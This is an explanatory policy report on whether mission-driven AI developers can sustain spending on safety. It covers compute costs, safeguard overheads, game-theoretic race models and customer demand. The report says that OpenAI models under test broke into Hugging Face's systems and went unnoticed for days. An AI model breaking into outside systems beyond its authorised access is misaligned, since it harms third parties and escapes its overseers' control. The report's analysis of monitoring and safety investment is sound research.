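# Whether Mission-Driven AI Developers Can Afford to Invest in Harm Mitigation

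## What mitigation costs and which developers have a mission that calls for it

Some organisations that build artificial intelligence have a stated public purpose, such as safety, which they say can outweigh profit. These mission-driven developers range from small charities to Anthropic and OpenAI, two frontier companies, whose models are among the most capable in the world. Suppose one of these developers has a fixed number of chips for the next month, and each chip can do only one job at a time. It can use them to answer customers' requests, which brings in money now. It can use them for capability research, which makes models more able and may bring in more money later and keep the developer level with its rivals. Or it can use them for safety research, which tries to make models controllable, honest and hard to misuse. Safety research may prevent harm, but its return is much less certain.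 Can a developer with a mission keep giving safety a serious share of its chips, staff, money and time and still be in business next year?

Compute is the processing power of these specialised chips. Developers use it to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and they rarely have enough. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Nvidia's AI chips cost over $30,000 each and that a shortage was affecting even Nvidia's own researchers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's "most intense internal conversations" are about who gets compute. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, he has also complained that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard for OpenAI to invest in research of any kind.

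### Four kinds of cost

Mitigation investment is the money, staff, compute and time a developer uses to prevent harm from its AI systems, plus the business it gives up to do so. Only some of this would appear in an ordinary budget.

To mitigate harm, a developer has to pay researchers, security engineers, people who review suspicious activity, and sometimes outside evaluators. Software can take over much of the reviewing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an automated system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records a week of work by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and only the 50 or so most urgent go to a human. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal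 risk teams. Someone will have to spend time hosting these evaluators and answering their questions.

Compute is the next cost, because safety researchers need chips for the same reason other researchers do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research as a combination of people, who have ideas, and chips, which are used to test them. Neither is much use without the other, so a developer that hires fifty safety researchers but gives them the lowest priority for chips gets little from hiring them.

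Safeguard overhead is the extra compute, delay or wrongly refused requests that a protective measure adds to a running product. One such measure is a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported tests of this measure for Claude, Anthropic's model. Serving the same requests took 23.7% more compute, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The added refusals look trivial, but the added compute means that a fixed stock of chips can serve about 19% fewer requests. Better engineering can reduce the overhead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four designs, and the most efficient was also the hardest to break. It first runs a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute, and keeps the more compute-intensive classifiers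 for a second stage.

OpenAI has given a similar figure for a different safeguard, its new monitoring system for its riskiest work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it monitors. That percentage does not apply to OpenAI's total spending. The company says it will not bill customers for the added cost.

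The remaining costs, delay and refused business, may never appear in any account. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code, and an unreleased model called Astra might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and tested its safeguards in the meantime, so its chips did not all stand idle. But it lost time on its next products, and no invoice shows the cost of that delay or of a contract that a developer turns down because it dislikes what the customer wants to do.

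### What the chips could have done instead

The accounting cost of a month of safety research is what the chips cost to own or rent. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of those chips, which can be much higher for a developer short of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a hypothetical but useful example of how a frontier company might divide its compute. The blog version of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026) adds a second division, in which the company deliberately slows its capability research.

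| Use of the chips | Ordinary division | Slower capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The missing 2% and 1% are customer use that feeds back into training.)

A developer with 10,000 chips and the ordinary division has 400 chips on "other research" and 1,900 serving customers. If it doubles the 400 by taking chips from the 1,900, it loses about a fifth of its capacity to serve customers. This might hardly matter if demand were slack. In September 2026 it would have mattered a good deal to OpenAI, which was so short of capacity that it stopped taking new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*. OpenAI has also written that its revenue "directly tracks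 available compute". That is probably too simple a guide to what one more chip earns, because revenue also pays for compute, so the two would rise together anyway.

If the developer takes the 400 chips from capability research, it gives up only a sixteenth of that budget. Tadepalli borrows a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

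With the same staff and fifteen-sixteenths of the compute, capability work would progress at 0.9375^0.45, or about 97%, of its former speed. Doubling the small research budget would therefore slow it by roughly 3%. The exponents are a modelling choice, and the calculation doesn't cover the effects of a 3% lag, which could be almost nothing, or large if customers switch to whichever model is slightly ahead.

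Most of the 700 idle chips are not readily available, because Dean and Larsen count spares, machines that are down, and racks not yet in use as idle.

In the right-hand column, capability research loses 45 points of compute, and 32 points go to serving customers. A developer that slows down may therefore earn more for a while by selling the models it already has. How long that lasts depends on what its rivals do.

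All of these sums depend on telling safety research from capability research, which is often impossible. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it easier both to control and to sell. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, deliberately take a similar approach because they would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than let a company avoid a limit by relabeling its work. A company that classifies its own research has no such reason to be strict. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, which EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), relies on its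 own classification. Anthropic also makes the fair but convenient point, reported by IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share is a poor measure of total effort.

Compute still gets most of the attention because outsiders may be able to check it. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their compute and that independent auditors verify the reports. No comparable proposal exists for counting the business a company turned away.

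### Which developers have such a mission

The simplest kind of mission-driven developer is a charity, which has no owners to pay and is funded largely by grants and donations. A current example is LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. OpenAI also began as a charity funded by donors. It is now the best-known company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business that sells ChatGPT.

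Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, gives the purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's arrangements as its outside lawyers, describe this form in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as allowing directors to pursue profit and mission together. Under either description, the form sets no minimum for safety spending, and a board could plausibly claim to have met its duty with a large sum or a small one. Anthropic has added a trust whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of its directors.

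Governments can also fund a developer directly. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the open language model Apertus with the country's national supercomputing centre. Public money covered most of the cost, and the developers have no business that depends on the model.

Lastly, an ordinary company can have a safety group, as Alphabet does within Google DeepMind. The mission then belongs to the group or the laboratory, while the parent company answers to its shareholders. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, an unofficial wiki page and a weak source for precise details, describes DeepMind's safety research as part of the wider organisation, with no budget line of its own. If that is right, Alphabet could easily pay for a lot of safety work, but could also cut it without outsiders noticing.

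These kinds overlap. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have the balancing duty, and a nonprofit oversees them.

### Three senses of "afford"

People who disagree about whether such developers can afford mitigation are sometimes answering different questions.

One question is whether the developer has the resources. For a charity, this can decide whether it invests in mitigation. Anthropic is hardly short of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the AI companies, finds about $131 billion on hand in the company's filing and reads this as money it has barely begun to spend. Chips and experienced staff may be harder to get than money. The evidence on resources includes accounts, filings, prices and measured overheads, and it is fairly good where companies publish it.

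A developer may have the resources for mitigation and still be unable to spend them without falling behind its rivals. Brockman suggested at a conference that if the leading laboratories keep improving fast and roughly in step, the one with the most compute will eventually win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. On that assumption, any loss of compute hurts a laboratory's chances. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Both companies are describing a race they are in and are raising money for, so their statements are weak evidence of how far a lost month would set them back. Better evidence would compare developers that spent more on mitigation with similar ones that spent less, but there are very few developers to compare.

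It is also unclear whether a developer can keep spending on mitigation when its owners, staff or customers want otherwise. OpenAI's executives have told staff to treat revenue as their "North Star" ahead of a planned sale of shares, according to a Bloomberg report that Yildirim (2026) summarises in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier put the sale off until 2027, saying OpenAI needed the freedom to make decisions that were not obviously good for shareholders. In August he told a reporter that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, as Tech Brew noted. These statements could all be sincere, but OpenAI is clearly under commercial pressure.

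Anthropic has also had public shareholders since it began trading in November 2026. It had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to value the shares less, especially if disputes like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to that status again.

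What developers did when a promise became expensive to keep is better evidence than their legal documents and voting rights, which show who could stop the spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on the control of very powerful AI. People familiar with the team later told Fortune (2024) that it got far less and that the company reassessed the team's budget every quarter. OpenAI had the chips to keep its promise, whereas a small charity may face no pressure to cut safety research but have very few chips for it.

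### Four views

There are four competing views on whether mission-driven developers can sustain investment in mitigation. The first is that competition makes it unsustainable, because a developer that spends more on preventing harm than its rivals do will fall behind them. The second is that commercial success pays for it. Morley and colleagues attribute this belief to Anthropic's founders, and OpenAI says that growth funds safety along with research and infrastructure. The third is that the right owners, charter and board can protect the spending even when cutting it would be more profitable. The fourth is that only limits shared by rivals can protect it. For instance, the AI Futures Project proposes in *How to pace the US frontier* that every company be required to devote a minimum share of compute to safety.

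## The case that competition leaves too little for mitigation

People who believe competition leaves too little for mitigation think no AI company can count on its rivals to spend as much on it. They don't usually think the companies are careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that every company invests less in safety than it would prefer, while their relative positions stay much the same. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together.

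Some company leaders describe themselves as constrained by competition. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

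Economists have modeled the argument as a game to test whether its conclusion follows from the incentives alone, without relying on what companies say about themselves.

### The 2013 model

The idea goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The lower μ is, the less capability decides the race and the more a team can gain by taking fewer precautions.

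Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

If none of n teams knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Lower safety hurts a team only when it wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected harm to each team shrinks as the number of teams grows. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero.

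More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when the same two fully hostile teams learn how capable they are. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

### The University of Chicago model

Teams in the 2013 model have no budgets, so it can't show what happens when developers have more money or when the same money is spread over more of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds budgets. Firms in its model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. More speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while more safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. Being first is worth a great deal, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever causes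 it. In equilibrium, each firm chooses the best split it can, given the others' choices.

If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic. A firm with four rivals is less likely to build AGI first than a firm with one, so it has less reason to spend on making its own AGI safe. It also has more rivals it could beat to AGI with a little extra speed.

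In the model, a larger budget for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, AGI has positive expected value and extra resources can make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above that number, the effect on safety reverses. Firms then race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because staying out would not protect them. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

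Another result is more encouraging for a mission-driven developer. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But it is difficult to make such a commitment convincing.

### A worked example

A much simpler game, invented for this report as an illustration, shows where these results come from. It does not predict anything about real companies.

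Each of n firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and 1 − x into safety. A firm wins with probability equal to its own x divided by the sum of all the firms' x. If it wins, it causes a disaster with probability x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. Losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The expected payoff of firm i is therefore

xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

Suppose all the firms have chosen the same x and one of them considers raising its own by 1% (from 0.300 to 0.303, say). Its chance of winning goes up by about (n−1)/n percent. Its chance of being safe if it wins goes down by x/(1−x) percent. It keeps speeding up until the two are equal, so

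x/(1−x) = (n−1)/n, which gives x = (n−1)/(2n−1).

Any firm that wins will have speed share x, so the risk of disaster is x. That risk is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five.

Two firms would both prefer a slower race, but each would have a reason to break an agreement to slow down. If each put only 10% into speed, each would have an expected payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.33. Either firm could then raise its share to 23%, which would increase its own payoff to 0.54 and reduce the other's to 0.27.

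If one of the two is instead a mission-driven developer that values a safe outcome equally no matter who wins, it chooses x ≈ 0.09 in equilibrium and its rival chooses x ≈ 0.23. The rival still cares only about winning, but it can be more careful because its competitor is slower. Risk falls from 33% to about 19%.

The mission-driven firm keeps its speed share above zero, although it has no interest in winning for its own sake. If it stopped while its rival stayed at 0.23, the rival would certainly win and the risk would be 23%. By staying in the race, it sometimes wins in place of a more dangerous firm. This is a common defence of safety-minded companies working at the frontier, and it is correct in this example. But it justifies a speed share only about two-fifths as large as the rival's, and a firm that used it to justify matching its rival would raise the risk again.

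Restraint also lowers the firm's chance of winning from 50% to 29%. Suppose winning funds the next round, so that the firm starts that round with 29% of the industry's resources and its rival with 71%. If both choose their splits again, the mission-driven firm's chance of winning falls to 16%. After a few rounds it has hardly any budget left for mitigation or anything else. This is the strongest reason to doubt that such a firm can keep spending on mitigation, and it applies even though the spending worked.

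The world may be no worse off when the careful firm falls behind. In the second round the risk is only 13%, because a dominant rival facing little competition has no reason to hurry. This result depends on there being only one rival. With two ordinary rivals, the mission-driven firm's restraint lowers the risk from 40% to just 33%, and its own chance of winning falls from 33% to 18%.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar pattern in a far more detailed model of three laboratories that share the danger while AI takes over AI research. Each laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research and 5% in safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When one laboratory cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35% of their compute, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction they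 would get if all three cut capability research to almost nothing.

Gan also raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%. The laboratories respond by racing harder, putting all of the remaining 75% of their compute into capability research. The risk still falls to 54%, but it would have fallen further if they had not raced harder.

These percentages are not evidence of how strong competition is. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories will choose to put half their compute into research. Their payoffs also exclude revenue from customers, so a laboratory can take chips away from its customers without lowering its payoff. A real company would lose revenue, which matters most if it needs this year's sales to pay for next year's chips.

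### What changes with different assumptions

In the worked example, the winner takes the whole prize, firms are not liable for harm, they choose without seeing each other's choices, and their safety spending does not improve the product. The table changes one of these conditions at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk with two firms | Risk with three firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 40% |
| After a safe win, each loser gets half as much as the winner | 20% | 25% |
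| A winner that causes a disaster pays a sum equal to the prize | 17% | 20% |
| One firm fixes its split first, in public | 30% | 39% |
| A dollar of safety spending does a fifth as much for the firm's chance of winning as a dollar of speed | 17% | 25% |

Three firms are more dangerous than two in every row of the table. This may be the least secure of the Chicago conclusions, because every row assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), studies a game in which any player's technology can cause one, and the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone. In that game a single developer is still the safest case, but two rivals are the worst, and adding more makes them less reckless. However many rivals a player has, loosening its restrictions raises the danger by the full amount, but its chance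 of winning improves less when there are more players. That improvement is proportional to (N−1)/N² for N players, which is 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five.

Gan finds that if each additional laboratory brings its own danger, laboratories may race less hard as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that competition can make firms wait too long, because each wants to learn from a rival's experiments before releasing anything itself. They expect a race to the bottom more often when the firms' technologies are similar. So the number of AI companies is a poor measure of how much pressure any one of them is under.

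How much depends on being first has a larger effect. In the worked example, giving the losers a prize half the size of the winner's cuts the risk by well over a third. In Gan's model, a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level, which is some way from winner-take-all. If a head start counted for half as much, laboratories would put 8% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%; if it counted for twice as much, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows. Polborn finds that when an advantage is decisive enough, everyone is as reckless as possible, even if they all value winning far less than they fear a catastrophe.

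Enmity has the same role in the 2013 model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on that model, suggests that a weak first-mover advantage is one reason a firm might much prefer a rival's success to a disaster. A windfall clause is a promise, made before anyone knows who will win, to share extremely large profits. It would make losing less bad without requiring anyone to slow down.

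What a developer expects the winner to gain therefore largely determines how much delay it thinks it can accept. If it believes that customers switch easily between models and that several companies can stay in business, a few weeks' delay is an ordinary commercial setback. If it believes that the first company to automate its own research will leave the others behind permanently, almost any delay seems too long. Both beliefs are common in the industry, sometimes within the same company.

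A winner liable for the value of the prize after a disaster would choose half as much speed, however many rivals it had. This assumes that the company still exists, that it has the money, and that a court can make it pay. That is plausible for a data leak or a wave of fraud, but not for the catastrophes in these models, where the penalty would have to come earlier, as a fine for dangerous conduct or an insurance premium that rises with risk. The competitive argument is therefore weaker for everyday harms than for the extreme ones that most concern safety-minded developers.

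In the worked example, a purely commercial firm that must publicly commit to its split before its rival does puts 28% into speed instead of 33%. Its rival then chooses 32%. Both firms are better off, as in the Chicago result on commitment, but the one that moves second gains about eight times as much, so each would rather let the other go first.

Fudenberg and Koh study how this problem unfolds over time. Two firms advance until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger lasts as long as either is still advancing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where further progress would add more to the risk of ruin than to its profits. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 2% while its rival stood still. The firm carries on if the risk of ruin in that month is 1%. It stops if the risk is 3%, because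 it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

If news travels slowly, a firm that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival reacts, so both may keep going until disaster comes. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster when trust is low, with each firm thinking it likely enough that the other will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can do harm, because a firm that will learn quickly of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

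Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capability raised the danger. A developer that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry, but one that sees its rival stop has a reason to stop too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping is also permanent, which makes it much easier to believe in than any pause a real company has announced. OpenAI's halt to some of its training in August 2026, for example, lasted two weeks.

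Fudenberg and Koh's model also bears on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that it is, arguing that people exaggerate the rewards of racing and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In the model, the answer depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm wants to continue whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop as long as the other does too. A developer that holds back in the first case just falls behind, but in the second its restraint might lead the other side to stop, if the other side can see it.

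There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more but added to their own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that cautious people would make fewer unsafe choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

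The other player's last move did matter. In the fullest analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind made unsafe choices significantly more likely in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show whether racing makes people less careful than they would be otherwise. The risk also fell only on the person who took it. Still, players who copy each other's unsafe choices may also copy each other's safe ones, and a mission-driven developer has to hope that competitors will do roughly the same.

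**Safety and the product.** In the last row of the table, safety spending helps a firm win, but only a fifth as much as spending on speed does. With two firms, that is enough to halve the risk. If safety spending helped a third as much, the two firms would spend nothing on speed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a version of this in which two teams share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions may be found out and lose its customers for that round. If skipping them makes a team one and a half times as fast, it gets 60% of the market against a careful rival, instead of the 50% it would get by being careful too. A one-in-six chance of being found out cancels that advantage, ignoring the cost of the precautions.

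Customers can notice some failures much more easily than others. A business will notice if a model leaks its files or deletes a database, and may pay more for one that doesn't. It has no way to notice that the developer has put too few people on controlling the model after next. If the market rewards only the safety that customers can see, competition may lead developers to spend a good deal on preventing leaks and deletions but little on controlling future models.

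## The case that commercial success pays for mitigation

A company with large revenues can pay for precautions its customers never notice, if it chooses to. Anthropic's strategy depends on this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls the strategy a "middle way" between refusing to build powerful AI and building it recklessly fast. Amodei thinks that if careful people refuse, the world loses the benefits or authoritarian governments get the technology. Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and to make safety something AI companies compete on.

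The view combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Revenue from leading models pays for more safety research than donors could. Customers pay for models they can rely on and trust, so some mitigation earns back its cost. And when a careful company does well, its rivals copy its practices.

### Revenue and research money

Charities working on AI safety depend on a few donors and can lose a lot of money at once. The FTX Future Fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million in roughly six months of 2022, then closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors provided this money because they expect customers to pay Anthropic a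 great deal. If 1% of it went to safety research, that would be over $1 billion, more than thirty times what the Future Fund gave.

Success also enriches people who may care about safety. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold a combined stake worth an estimated $232 billion, and they could give some of it to work that no company has a reason to fund. Partly for this reason, some people in AI safety want the field to rely more on businesses and less on charities. They also argue that a business soon learns whether anyone wants its product, while a charity can please its donors for years without learning whether its work matters. But the same wealth could make staff less willing to accept a costly delay. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price will react if safety decisions hurt profits, and that investors will then have reasons to press the company.

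A more serious problem is that a company has to stay near the frontier to earn this money, which speeds up the race that its safety research is supposed to make less dangerous. Suppose a company has $10 billion for research and spends 6% of it on safety, the share of research compute that Anthropic estimated for one week in July. It would spend $600 million on safety and most of the other $9.4 billion on more capable models. A charity that spends $30 million on safety does a twentieth as much safety research, but it doesn't speed up the race.

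Which is better depends on where the $9.4 billion would otherwise have gone. If investors would have given it to a less careful rival, the company has added $600 million of safety research without speeding up AI development. If they would have invested it outside AI, the company has funded the same research but has also made the dangers of AI arrive sooner.

Amodei (2026) concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei warns about. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares.

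Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission, but this is his own account. The two-firm example in the previous section doesn't depend on his word. It supports staying in the race, but only if the careful firm's share of spending on speed is about two-fifths of its rival's. The example gives a careful firm no reason to try to lead, though Anthropic's lead doesn't prove that it spends too much on speed, since a company can also be ahead because its researchers are better.

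Amodei no longer thinks that paying for safety research is enough. In his September essay, he wrote that companies must also slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up.

### Who benefits from a precaution

Some customers do say that they value a developer's precautions. The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks gave Claude to 2,500 of its developers. Gunjan Patel, a director of engineering there, said that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more than other LLMs", as VentureBeat reported. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.)

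Some precautions mainly protect the customer, by making a model reliable and keeping data secure. Palo Alto Networks, for example, would suffer if a model leaked its code or wrote insecure software. Other precautions protect third parties from people who misuse the model, for instance to commit fraud or make a weapon. Still others protect everyone in the long run by keeping future models under human control. But customers have much less reason to pay for precautions that protect other people.

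In this invented example, a developer can take three precautions, each of which costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm. Customers will pay up to the value of the harm they avoid by choosing this developer, and courts make the developer pay for a tenth of the harm to other people.

| Precaution | Customers would pay | Damages avoided | Commercial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing errors and leaks | $8 million | $0.2 million | $8.2 million |
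| Blocking misuse | $0.5 million | $0.95 million | $1.45 million |
| Keeping control of future models | almost nothing | almost nothing | almost nothing |

A company interested only in profit would take the first precaution and skip the other two, though each of those two prevents harm worth five times its cost. If courts made the company pay for a fifth of the harm to others instead of a tenth, blocking misuse would return $2.4 million and become profitable.

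When an AI system is misused, the customer may be causing the harm. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had it produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The users got what they asked for, while the people pictured had no influence over xAI as customers. xAI restricted the feature amid a public outcry and an investigation by California's attorney general.

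Honest customers may also dislike precautions against misuse. To find misuse, a developer may need to store conversations and have people read some of them. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and had them choose between hypothetical subscriptions. They valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, compared with $6.46 for avoiding sponsored answers and $2.97 for keeping their conversations out of training. So a developer that reviews conversations to protect other people may have to charge its customers less.

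Customers have a different reason not to pay for control of future models. Some of them worry about a disaster, but one caused by any developer would harm everyone, so a customer who buys from the careful developer is no safer than one who buys from its careless rival. Each customer therefore has a reason to leave the extra cost to others, even if all of them understand the danger.

One reply is that the same work can protect several groups. VentureBeat argues that the tools Anthropic uses to look for signs of deception inside a model also catch inconsistent behaviour, which businesses dislike. This is plausible for research on today's models, but much less so for security against a foreign intelligence service or plans to control a model that doesn't exist yet.

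Another reply is that accidents can make a distant danger visible. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took several days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, which became public in July 2026. This was a small loss of control with an identifiable corporate victim. People who want AI safety to be a business expect such incidents to help it grow, as expensive data breaches helped cybersecurity become a large industry.

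The comparison with cybersecurity has a weakness, though, because a company that buys cybersecurity is protecting itself, and Hugging Face could not have bought protection from OpenAI's tests. Before the incident, OpenAI's commercial interests seem to have worked against caution. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two employees had told executives they were worried about how the company monitored models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time.

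### Whether buyers choose safer models

The evidence that businesses choose safer models, or pay more for them, is thin, and much of it comes from people with money at stake. VentureBeat credits safety work for Anthropic's rise to 40% of business spending on language models, compared with 27% for OpenAI. Those figures come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and put OpenAI's share at about 56%. The two firms may have measured different groups of buyers, but neither result is reliable enough to establish which company leads, much less whether safety work is the reason.

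In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, executives consistently attributed their use of Anthropic for programming and data analysis to the rapid improvement in its models' capabilities (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). Trust and data security also mattered, but as protection for the buyer. Some 65% preferred products from established suppliers where they had the choice, citing trust as one reason, and over a third preferred closed models, partly because of data security.

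An older Menlo survey seems to show more customer demand for safety. In it, 46% of organisations moving to a new model cited "security and safety considerations", slightly more than cited price (44%) or performance (42%), according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). But a company worried only about its own data could have chosen that answer. According to the same passage, some businesses switched to Anthropic when its new model became the best available.

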